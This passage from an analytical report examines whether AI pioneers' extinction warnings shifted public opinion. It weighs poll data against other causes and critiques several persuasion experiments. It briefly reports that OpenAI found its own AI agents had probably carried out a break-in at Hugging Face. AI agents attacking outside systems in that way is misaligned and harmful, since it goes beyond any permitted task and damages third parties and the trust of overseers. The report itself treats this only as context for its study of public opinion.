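The Argument found that 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI likely, and that a quarter of all voters thought so without putting AI in their top two issues. Only about 2 percent of voters therefore did both, or roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. Another 4 percent of voters put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, which is 5 or 6 percent of everyone who didn't think it likely. Voters who expected extinction were thus barely more likely than others to call AI a top issue, and most voters who did call it one weren't expecting extinction. They were probably thinking of jobs, data centres or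 their children's schooling.

Some people say that AI will probably kill everyone but rank it below food prices as a concern. The simplest explanation is that they hold the belief weakly. People with no real view will usually answer a pollster anyway, but their answers may not guide anything else they think or do. The contradictions in Yahoo's survey support this explanation, as does the loose use of "likely". If most of the 27 percent meant only that they could imagine AI killing everyone, their priorities make sense.

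Fatalism, the belief that nobody can prevent extinction, would produce the same ranking. But in April 2023 Rethink Priorities found that people who gave extinction within fifty years a higher probability were also more inclined to support a pause in AI research. Fatalists would have had little reason to want one. This evidence is three years older than The Argument's poll, and saying yes to a pause is as easy as agreeing with the CAIS statement, so it doesn't rule out fatalism. A pollster could test for fatalism directly by asking people who think extinction is likely whether anyone could prevent it.

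People may instead believe in the danger but have more urgent problems. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 71 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about being able to afford groceries, and 60 percent felt more anxious about their finances than a year before. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, favours a version of this explanation. He thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the United States, polls gave little sign of how much the decision would hurt Republicans.

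The categories may also hide some concern about AI. According to *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by the American polling firm Blue Rose Research, voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system rigged for the elite. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might then name the economy as a top issue, which could explain why so few voters choose AI overall. This explanation works less well for people who expect human extinction, because they would not class that as an economic issue.

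Weak belief and more urgent problems fit these results better than fatalism does. The two probably work together, because next month's rent easily outweighs a vague belief about an unspecified date. Both make it hard for an extinction warning to change what voters prioritise. On The Argument's figures, if the pioneers persuaded another 10 percent of voters that extinction was likely, and those voters ranked issues like the 27 percent who already think so, the share of voters putting AI in their top two issues would rise by less than one percentage point.

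## Separating the warnings from other causes

Most of the measured change in opinion about AI came between early 2022 and mid-2023, when awareness more than doubled in Britain and general unease jumped in the United States. The pioneers gave their most famous warnings at the end of that period, but several other things happened too.

### What else could have changed opinion

| Period | Other possible causes | Pioneer warnings |
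|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to February 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | None of the seven listed earlier |
| March to June 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Google opens Bard to most of the world | Pause letter, Hinton's exit, CAIS statement |
| July 2023 to December 2024 | More people use AI at home and at work | *60 Minutes*, Nobel speech, BBC estimate |
| 2025 | News of chatbot-related suicides; fear of job losses | Statement on superintelligence |
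| 2026 | AI-related job cuts; disputes over data centres; the Hugging Face break-in; Jacob Coxon's resignation | Hinton's briefing in Congress and his Dublin speech |

Pollsters have mostly attributed the change in public opinion to ChatGPT. Ipsos (2026) reports that people in every country in its annual AI survey are more nervous than five years ago, and that almost all of the rise came in the first year of the series, as ChatGPT spread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) also links ChatGPT to a shift in Ipsos's results: across 31 countries, the share of people who expected AI to change their lives greatly rose by 6 points between 2022 and 2023, to 66 percent. Both attributions rest on timing, and the first warnings fit the timing nearly as well. But ChatGPT is the better explanation for the 6-point rise, because a warning about extinction gives people little reason to expect changes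 in their daily lives.

Fear for jobs explains public concern about AI in 2026 better than in 2023. Gallup (2026) found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025 and 75 percent before that. Most Americans therefore already expected job losses, but the increase is recent. It was steepest among adults under 30, rising from 62 to 75 percent in a year. In June 2026, after a wave of AI-related job cuts, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53 percent worried about their own job or that of someone they lived with. CBS News found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, so some of the recent worry about human survival may have started as worry about work.

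AI's rapid progress may have alarmed people even without scientists' warnings. In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face then gave them a concrete example of AI agents attacking real systems. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from the following autumn. Respondents most widely feared the kind of attack that had just happened, with 73 percent seeing a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 percent for AI eliminating many jobs and 33 percent for human extinction.

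The incidents and the later warnings seem to have had little effect on the belief that AI could get out of control and threaten humanity. Before the 2026 midterm elections, about 62 percent of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos they believed this, close to the pollster's result from August 2025, according to World Journal's *美國民調：多數選民認為川普政府與國會未認真看待AI風險* (2026). The statement on superintelligence and the Hugging Face break-in both came between those two polls. The 2026 sample included 3,526 registered voters, enough to detect a fairly small change. Over the same period, opposition to letting AI choose military targets rose from 49 to 57 percent.

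Films are another, much older influence. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that a notable share of people who answered in their own words had mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Films that old can't explain why awareness rose in 2023, but they may explain why so many people were already concerned when YouGov first asked.

### The 15-month gap in Britain

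The share of Britons naming AI as a cause of extinction rose from 7 to 17 percent between YouGov's two readings, but we can't tell from those readings how much of the rise came after Hinton's exit and the CAIS statement. The two events could have added about 2 points if the share had already reached 15 percent by the end of April 2023, or as many as 9 if it was still 8 percent. YouGov mentioned both ChatGPT and the CAIS statement when it reported the rise, but didn't try to estimate how much each had contributed.

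A measurement of public concern from late April would have helped a great deal, but it couldn't have separated the effect of GPT-4 from that of the pause letter, because the two came out within days of each other.

There may also be no correct way to divide the 10 points among the causes. The next table gives invented figures for the share of Britons who would have named AI in June 2023 under four different histories.

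| | Pioneers stay silent | Pioneers give warnings |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 7% | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 10% | 17% |

On these figures, ChatGPT alone adds 3 points and the warnings alone add 1. The other 6 points need both, because a chatbot that writes fluent essays makes the warnings believable, and the warnings give people a reason to fear the chatbot. The warnings therefore added 7 points in a world that already had ChatGPT, but would have added only 1 without it. The 7-point figure is more useful, since ChatGPT was going to exist whatever Hinton did.

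ChatGPT also helped cause the warnings. Bengio said an unexpected acceleration in AI led him to sign the pause letter. Part of ChatGPT's influence on the public may therefore have come through him and the other signatories.

### Comparing people by interview date

Researchers can sometimes separate a warning's effect from the effects of slower changes by using a survey that was already under way when the warning was published. If a pollster interviewed people from 25 May to 5 June 2023, only those who answered from 30 May, when the CAIS statement was published, could have heard of it. ChatGPT was equally available to both groups. If nothing else important happened that week, and the early and late respondents were otherwise alike, the difference between their answers estimates the statement's immediate effect.

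The second condition often fails because people who answer a survey on its first day tend to be easier to reach than people who answer after three reminders, and may be older or less busy. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured and check whether early and late respondents also differ on a question the warning should not affect, such as concern about asteroids.

An ordinary poll is also too small to detect a change of a few points. If 500 people answer before the event and 500 after it, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. If polls as large as YouGov's of 3 April 2023 had been taken on 29 and 31 May, that margin would have been about 1.2 points, even after allowing for weighting. They could have detected quite a small effect, but they wouldn't have shown whether it lasted until July.

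No published study appears to have made such a comparison for Hinton's exit, the CAIS statement or the warnings of 2025 and 2026. By chance, the timing of several polls nearly allowed one. The Yahoo/YouGov survey of October 2025 missed the release of the statement on superintelligence by a day. A survey of 2,064 American adults for Politico ended on 15 September 2026, the day before Hinton's briefing in Congress. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63 percent of them saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, including 17 percent who thought it almost certain. CBS News began interviewing for its own poll on the day of the briefing, but asked different questions.

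Even with a perfectly timed poll, it would have been hard to isolate the warnings' effect that month. Coxon had just resigned, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had published an essay in favour of slowing AI development shortly before the Politico survey. A difference in responses between 15 and 17 September might have been a delayed reaction to either event.

### Re-interviewing the same people

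Besides showing who changed their minds, a panel that re-interviews the same people gives more precise results than separate samples do. If *r* is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the answers in each round, the standard error of the average change among *n* people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1-r)}{n}}$$

With separate samples, the correlation *r* is zero. When *r* is 0.5, the margin of error is 29 percent smaller, because much of the sampling error is the same both times and cancels out.

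The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has run a panel like this on AI. It interviewed 1,241 American adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points, give or take about 3.6. If the center had interviewed different people in each round, the margin would have been about 4.9 points, and reducing it to 3.6 would have taken nearly twice as many respondents. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years fell by 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. Opinion about AI can therefore change quickly on one subject without becoming gloomier on others, which is some evidence against the idea that every grievance about AI makes people more afraid of it.

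None of the major pioneer warnings came between the two rounds, and the survey had no question about extinction. The second round ended on 19 July, a day before OpenAI says it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A third round would therefore be a good test of how opinion responded to the events of late 2026, although it could not separate the effects of Hinton's warnings, Coxon's resignation and the break-in.

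To connect changes of mind with warnings, researchers also need to know what each person saw. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* combines several rounds of interviews, starting shortly after ChatGPT's launch, with an analysis of news reports about ChatGPT to study whether reading the coverage changed people's awareness and feelings. A similar study of Hinton's exit would ask people which newspapers and programmes they followed, count the reports of his warning in each, and check whether people who followed the outlets with more reports changed their minds more. It would need interviews from before May 2023, so nobody can start one now.

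The closest test of a recent warning is a survey of one audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares answers from before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the campaigner quoted earlier, who is not one of the pioneers. Everyone who took part had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the survey provides little evidence of how a headline affects people who weren't looking for one.

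### Comparing countries

If some populations heard much more about the warnings than others, researchers can compare how far each one changed. The usual estimate is

$$(\text{high}_{\text{after}}-\text{high}_{\text{before}})-(\text{low}_{\text{after}}-\text{low}_{\text{before}})$$

where "high" and "low" are the levels of awareness or concern in places with more and less coverage. If awareness rose from 7 to 17 percent in a country where Hinton was constantly on the news, and from 7 to 14 percent in one where he was barely mentioned, the estimate would be 3 points. This relies on the assumption that both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

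The pioneers gave most of their warnings in English, so exposure to them should differ by language. YouGov has found that English-speaking Western countries are more negative about AI than Western European ones, as one would expect if the warnings had raised concern. But ChatGPT's launch and the American AI companies probably also received more coverage in English, and the countries may have differed before any of this happened. The range was narrow on extinction itself, with between 9 and 16 percent of people in each country including AI among their top three causes. Those figures also come from one point in time, so they can't show whether awareness rose faster where people heard more from Hinton.

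### Who had heard of the warnings

No pollster seems to have published a survey asking a national sample whether they had heard of Hinton, Bengio or the CAIS statement. The closest figure comes from a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 69 percent said they had followed AI companies' calls for a slowdown. That figure measures attention to Amodei and his rivals. It is also self-reported, and respondents may say they have followed a story because they feel they should have.

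Pollsters know how to check for this. In a survey of American registered voters, Caltech researchers asked which technology companies people had heard of and included one that they had made up, called Moros. Only 1.8 percent claimed to have heard of it, compared with at least 92 percent for each of the largest real companies. A poll on Hinton could include an invented scientist in the same way. If a share *c* claim to know Hinton and a share *f* claim to know the invented scientist, the share who really know Hinton is roughly

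$$\frac{c-f}{1-f}$$

With *c* at 30 percent and *f* at 10 percent, the true share would be about 22 percent.

The share of people who heard a warning limits how large its direct effect can be. If 20 percent of Americans heard a warning and national concern rose by 3 points as a result, a net 15 percent of the people who heard it must have become concerned. If only 5 percent heard it, the figure would have to be 60 percent, which is hard to believe of a news story. A good poll from June 2023 on how many people had heard the warnings would have ruled out some claims about their effect without further data.

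### Why a link with worry wouldn't settle the matter

Even if a poll had found that people who had heard of Hinton were much more worried about AI than people who hadn't, it wouldn't have shown that he caused the worry. The two groups could also differ in other ways, such as how often they use AI. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of frequent AI users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of people who never used AI.

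Using AI might have made people concerned, but people who were already concerned might also have tried ChatGPT to learn more about it. A general interest in technology could lead people both to use AI and to worry about it. Age is another possible explanation, because 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over.

Later figures give a rough idea of how much age could explain. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 73 percent of adults under 30 had used AI, compared with 52 percent of those aged 65 and over. Imagine equal numbers of people from these two age groups, and suppose that using AI has no effect on concern. Young people would make up 58.4 percent of the users and 36 percent of the non-users, so the concerned shares would be

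$$0.584\times60+0.416\times30\approx47.5$$

$$0.36\times60+0.64\times30=40.8$$

So age alone would produce a gap of nearly 7 points, about a quarter of the 26-point gap that YouGov found. Age may have explained more in 2023 if frequent users were younger then.

People who use AI and people who don't seem to differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI. In the April 2023 poll, people who had never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other causes of extinction, and it's hard to see how using a chatbot could explain that. But concern about nuclear weapons was almost identical in the two groups, at 70 and 69 percent, and didn't differ by age.

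By 2026 the relationship between use and pessimism had reversed, though on a different question. In the Annenberg panel's second round, 54 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, but some people may also have stopped using it because they came to dislike it. The share who hadn't used it in the past month had risen from 16 to 21 percent since the first round. Politics may also play a part. YouGov found that 28 percent of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18 percent of very liberal ones, while liberals had become much more concerned than conservatives about extinction.

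Any comparison between people who had and hadn't heard of Hinton would have the same problems. People who follow the news closely are more likely to know his name, and they also hear more about job losses, deepfakes and hacking. People already afraid of AI are more likely to click on an article about him.

### Effects that cancel out

Other causes can also hide an effect of the warnings. Americans' concern about extinction stayed flat, which could mean that the warnings did nothing, or that they raised concern by, for example, 4 points while growing familiarity with chatbots lowered it by the same amount.

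An offset of that size is possible. If 40 percent of adults started using AI regularly over those three years, and a net one in ten of them stopped being concerned as a result, the national figure would fall by 4 points. To hide a 15-point effect, nearly four in ten of the new users would have had to stop being concerned. The Annenberg figures make it more plausible than YouGov's 2023 poll did that using AI reassures some people, but not that it reassures so many. Familiarity could have hidden a modest effect of the warnings, but probably not a large one.

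People who never took up chatbots can't have been reassured by using them, so if the warnings were raising concern, it should have risen among those people. Testing this requires a panel survey, which follows the same people over time. The people who still avoid AI in 2026 are a smaller and probably more hostile group than those who had never tried it in 2023, so comparing non-users in the two years would exaggerate any rise.

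### Journalists and politicians

Hinton's warnings could also reach voters through politicians. Soon after the CAIS statement came out, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed an existential risk and that he wanted them to be "reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". Britons who heard only Sunak would still have learned that AI might be as dangerous as a pandemic. The effect on their concern is unclear, because Sunak may have made the danger more credible by taking it seriously but less alarming by offering reassurance.

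In the United States, politicians have pushed opinion in both directions. Senator Bernie Sanders, who convened Hinton's briefing, proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban developing superintelligence. President Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax". If Democrats listen to Sanders and Republicans to Trump, the same warning could raise concern among Democrats and lower it among Republicans, leaving the national figure roughly unchanged. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. That difference fits this explanation, but the gap between liberals and conservatives had begun to open earlier.

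Indirect effects also make it harder to adjust for other causes. A researcher who holds the amount of AI news constant to remove ChatGPT's influence also removes any effect the warnings had by generating news. And if Coxon or Amodei took the danger more seriously because Hinton did, some of the reaction to them in September 2026 was a delayed effect of his exit from Google. A researcher comparing dates would attribute that reaction to Coxon or Amodei instead.

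Public opinion also influenced the warnings. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that its statement "affirms growing public sentiment" and cited the Reuters poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future. Hinton's exit may have contributed to that figure, but the CAIS statement can't have, because it came after the poll. The pioneers also influenced the polling itself, since the pause letter probably prompted YouGov's survey of 3 April 2023.

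## Experiments that show people extinction warnings

Unlike polls, randomised experiments can isolate the effect of a warning, because ChatGPT, job losses and party politics affect people who see the warning and people who don't alike. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran large experiments of this kind in 2024. Several smaller studies have shown people extinction warnings without a comparison group, which makes their results harder to trust.

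### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The experiments tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes, as Emily Bender and others have complained. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's were about existential risks, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

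Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant. They print the headlines in an appendix and don't say in the article whether any of them named Hinton, Bengio or another expert. The experiments couldn't have isolated the influence of a name anyway, because they varied the subject of the headlines and not the speaker.

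All the participants came from Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. Participants rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures:

- Capability: how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it, from 1 to 5 in February and on both a 1-to-5 and a 1-to-10 scale in June.
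- Likelihood: how likely the outcome is within the next ten years, from 1 to 10, in May and June.
- Impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened, from 1 to 10, in May and June.

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks effects that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
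|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

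The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three or four would still pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. Registering them beforehand at least stops researchers from running many tests and reporting only those that worked.

An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 participants moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stayed where they were. That is a modest shift for five alarming headlines in a row, but the effect in June was nearly the same, at 0.25. The June effect on the ten-point scale was 0.31, which is weaker than it looks, because a shift of 0.25 on a scale with four steps corresponds to about 0.56 on a scale with nine. The 95 percent range for the ten-point result, calculated from the published p-value, runs from roughly 0 to 0.6, so the two June results don't contradict each other,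 but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Some of the effect may not be specific to extinction. In February the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18, nearly two-thirds as much. Reading five frightening stories may make people gloomier about AI in general. A control group that reads nothing can't rule this out, because the existential group differs from it both in reading about AI and in reading about catastrophe. Texts other than scientists' warnings can also have this kind of effect. In a preprint, *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, people who learned about social networks where AI agents talk only to one another came to see AI as more of an existential threat, especially if they used AI heavily.

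None of the three measures records how worried people say they are. Capability comes closest to stated probability, but the question combines what AI will do with what it could do. Hoes and Gilardi saw this problem after the February experiment and added the separate questions about likelihood and impact. Yet the effects on existential risks that they report in numbers are all effects on capability. Their firmest finding is therefore that extinction headlines persuade some people that AI could cause a catastrophe, not necessarily that it will.

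Many people in the control group had probably seen a headline about Hinton or the CAIS statement in 2023, months before the experiments. If those warnings had already persuaded the people who were easiest to persuade, the experiments understate the effect of a first warning.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

The only evidence for distraction comes from the May experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Half of the May participants were British, so a difference between the two countries might explain why the results differed, but with 69 hypotheses, chance is at least as good an explanation.

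The June results are precise enough to show that if the existential headlines made Americans take immediate harms less seriously, they did so by a very small amount. The 95 percent confidence intervals for immediate harms, calculated from the p-values, extend no lower than about −0.2 on a ten-point scale for capability, likelihood and impact.

Respondents also rated immediate harms higher than existential risks, on both capability and likelihood, even when they had just read about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, objects that the results show only that people consider existential risks less likely, as they should, since some of the immediate harms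 are already happening. The objection is fair, because a person can worry more about the less likely of two dangers if it is much worse.

The impact ratings don't settle this, because they are hard to take literally. Participants gave existential risks about the same impact as immediate harms and benefits, but they probably didn't think a catastrophe for humanity would matter about as much as biased software or better medicine. More likely, many used the upper part of the scale for anything that sounded important, or found it hard to rate the size of an event they didn't expect.

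The commentary also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument himself. He called the article an opportunity to admit "that I was wrong", though he had changed his mind more than a year before it came out. He distinguishes the distraction of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from the distraction of campaign groups that influence policy. He doubts that campaign groups have been distracted either, because those concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats that part of the dispute as open. A ministry with one team and one budget has to choose between problems, unlike a survey participant, and an experiment with headlines can't measure how it chooses.

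### Real articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested complete news articles and videos instead of headlines. For each one, it recruited 50 people through Prolific, who answered the same questions about extinction before and after reading or watching it.

Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, reports the first round, which tested ten items on 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The American items were two YouTube videos, one featuring Elon Musk and one by the entertainer PewDiePie, a CNN video and a CNBC article about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from Salon, Vox and the Washington Post. The Dutch items were an article from the newspaper AD and two from Trouw. Neither Hinton nor Bengio appears in any of the titles. AD's headline is about a former Google executive who warns of the dangers of AI, but this can't be Hinton, who was still at Google when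 the results came out in March 2023.

The share of participants who showed greater awareness after seeing an item averaged 40 percent and ranged from 26 to 64 percent. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Even the higher figure is below the 26 percent that Rethink Priorities estimated for American adults in June 2023, without showing them an article first. Differences in samples and wording can evidently affect estimates as much as reading an article about extinction does.

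The second round, in April 2023, tested seven items on 350 Americans and added a question about concern on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the changes. Several are approximate, and a dash means the Observatory gives no figure.

| Item | People in the title or byline | Participants with greater awareness | Rise in mean probability, points | Rise in mean concern, 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN video on pausing AI experiments | Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
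| CNBC item on a six-month pause | Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on stopping AI going rogue | None | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| Time, on uncontrollable AI | Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | – | 4 | 1.3 |
| Time, on shutting AI down | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on AI wiping out humanity | An AI "godfather" | 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | None | 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

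The Fox News article is the only item whose title mentions a pioneer. The "godfather" is almost certainly Hinton, who had said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. The CNN and CNBC items concern the pause that Bengio had publicly supported, so they may mention him too. The Fox News article had one of the weakest effects on all three measures, which seems at first to be evidence against the idea that Hinton is unusually persuasive.

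But 50 people per item are too few to rank the items reliably. The gap in awareness between the Fox article and the CNN video is 18 points, and its margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times0.70}{50}+\frac{0.48\times0.52}{50}}\approx0.19$$

or 19 points. The items also differ in length, format, argument and outlet all at once, and the Observatory suspects that the outlet mattered, because participants trusted Fox News less than the others. A commenter on the first round's results gave a good example of the difficulty. The CNN video about Hawking did unusually well, which another reader put down to Hawking's reputation, but most of it is an interview with a documentary filmmaker.

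The awareness figures may also overstate the effect. The Observatory counted participants as more aware if they named AI after the item but not before, or if they moved it higher in their list of three causes. It didn't subtract those who moved AI down or dropped it. People who answer an open question twice rarely give identical lists, so some would count as more aware even after reading something unrelated to AI. The changes in mean probability and mean concern don't have this flaw, because falls offset rises in an average.

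### Asking the same people before and after

Suppose Joan, the invented bus driver, lists nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic as likely causes of human extinction. She then reads the Economist's article on rogue AI and answers the same question again a few minutes later. If she now lists AI, the article may have convinced her, or it may have reminded her of something she already believed but hadn't thought of. Or she may think the researcher is checking whether she read the article, and list AI to show that she did.

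Joan has strong clues about what the researcher hopes to find. Before reading anything, she has given a percentage for extinction caused by AI and rated her concern about it. The April participants also gave their views on a six-month pause before and after the warning, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. When every question is about AI and only a warning about AI separates the two rounds, participants can take a repeated question as a request for a different answer. A design without a control group is very open to such demand effects because every participant gets the same clues and there is nobody to compare them with.

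A control group that answered the questions before and after reading an unrelated article would remove part of the problem. If 52 percent of the Economist's readers moved AI up their lists, and 16 percent of people who read about football did the same, the Economist article could account for at most 36 points. The comparison still wouldn't show how many of those points came from politeness, because people who read about football feel no pressure to say they worry about AI. To reduce that pressure, researchers can hide the survey's purpose by adding questions on other subjects, or ask the second set of questions days later in what looks like a different study. They can also skip the first set of questions and compare separate groups, as Hoes and Gilardi did.

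The bias can also make the effect look smaller than it is. Some people dislike contradicting an answer they gave ten minutes earlier, so they would stick to a low number even if the article had changed their minds.

Comparing the two sets of studies gives a rough idea of how much the design matters. The April items raised concern by an average of 1.2 points, or 12 percent of the scale's range. The Zurich headlines raised ratings of AI's capability by 6 or 7 percent of the range on the five-point scale and about 3 percent on the ten-point scale. Demand effects need not explain the whole gap, because the questions were different and a full article should persuade more people than a few headlines. But the Observatory's figures are best read as an upper estimate.

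The participants weren't typical Americans either. In a comment on the first round, Peter Wildeford warned against drawing conclusions from Prolific samples without reweighting them, because 74 percent of Prolific users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology, which deals with the political part of the problem.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a similar before-and-after comparison with a live audience. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered surveys both before and after the event.

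People estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the analysis used the midpoint of each. The range from 40 to 60 percent counted as 50 and the next one up counted as 70, so the median could not rise by less than 20 points. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

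People who had heard least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This gradient is mild evidence that the event changed some minds and didn't just produce polite answers. Everybody in the hall felt the same social pressure, and the groups had started from similar estimates, so the newcomers didn't have more room to rise. But experts may find it easier to resist pressure. The survey also asked about familiarity only afterwards, when people who had just changed their minds might have felt that they had known little before. And the downward shift among experts comes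 from two people.

The audience was far from typical. Even before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend an evening talk with that title are probably more willing than most to take its argument seriously. The survey may also have lost some people who weren't convinced, since 40 answered only the first questionnaire and annoyed listeners are more likely to leave early. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the analysis of its effect, though he and Kestin acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

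An hour of argument moved this audience's mean estimate about as much as one news item moved the Observatory's first participants, possibly because so many people in the hall already knew the arguments. If so, a warning from Hinton in 2026 would probably change opinion less than one in 2023, because fewer people are hearing the idea for the first time.

### A contest between messages

Trippenbach and colleagues asked a more practical question, namely which messages about AI make people want to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw four messages at a time, fifteen times over, and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. A simple way to score a message in a test of this kind is

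$$\frac{\text{times picked as most}-\text{times picked as least}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Jobs came top, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

The last-place result is unlikely to be due to chance, because each message appeared about 3,500 times. But the scores are only relative. Each time one message was picked as "most", another was picked as "least", so the scores would look the same whether all 18 messages inspired people to write to Congress or none did. The test also recorded what people thought would move them, which isn't always what actually moves them. And it didn't measure beliefs, so a message could have convinced every participant that extinction was likely and still have scored below one about children.

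The test included only three messages about extinction, and a single message can change a theme's average score considerably. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled the average below zero. Without it, the average would have been zero. A different extinction message, such as one quoting a famous scientist, might have done better or worse than the three tested.

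The result also suits the people who published it. The Seismic Foundation, where two of the four authors work, had already surveyed five countries to find out which worries about AI would mobilise people, and the paper uses the test to support a strategy built on jobs and children. Its abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but that theme came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. But Trippenbach and colleagues have no reason to belittle the danger. They say early warnings moved them to act, and they want the public to support rules that would also reduce the risk of extinction.

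They partly explain the last-place result with a psychological theory that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They concede that nobody has shown this for AI, and the theory fits the Zurich experiments poorly. The headlines in those experiments raised people's ratings of existential risk, but if people dismissed extinction warnings, the ratings should have stayed the same or fallen. A simpler reading that fits both findings is that a warning can make extinction seem more possible without making people want to do anything about it. Similarly, most voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely didn't put AI among their top two issues.

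### How long the effects last

None of these researchers report surveying participants again on a later day. The Harvard audience answered the second survey at the event, and the Observatory says it examined only short-term effects. All the figures above therefore describe people who had just seen or heard the warning.

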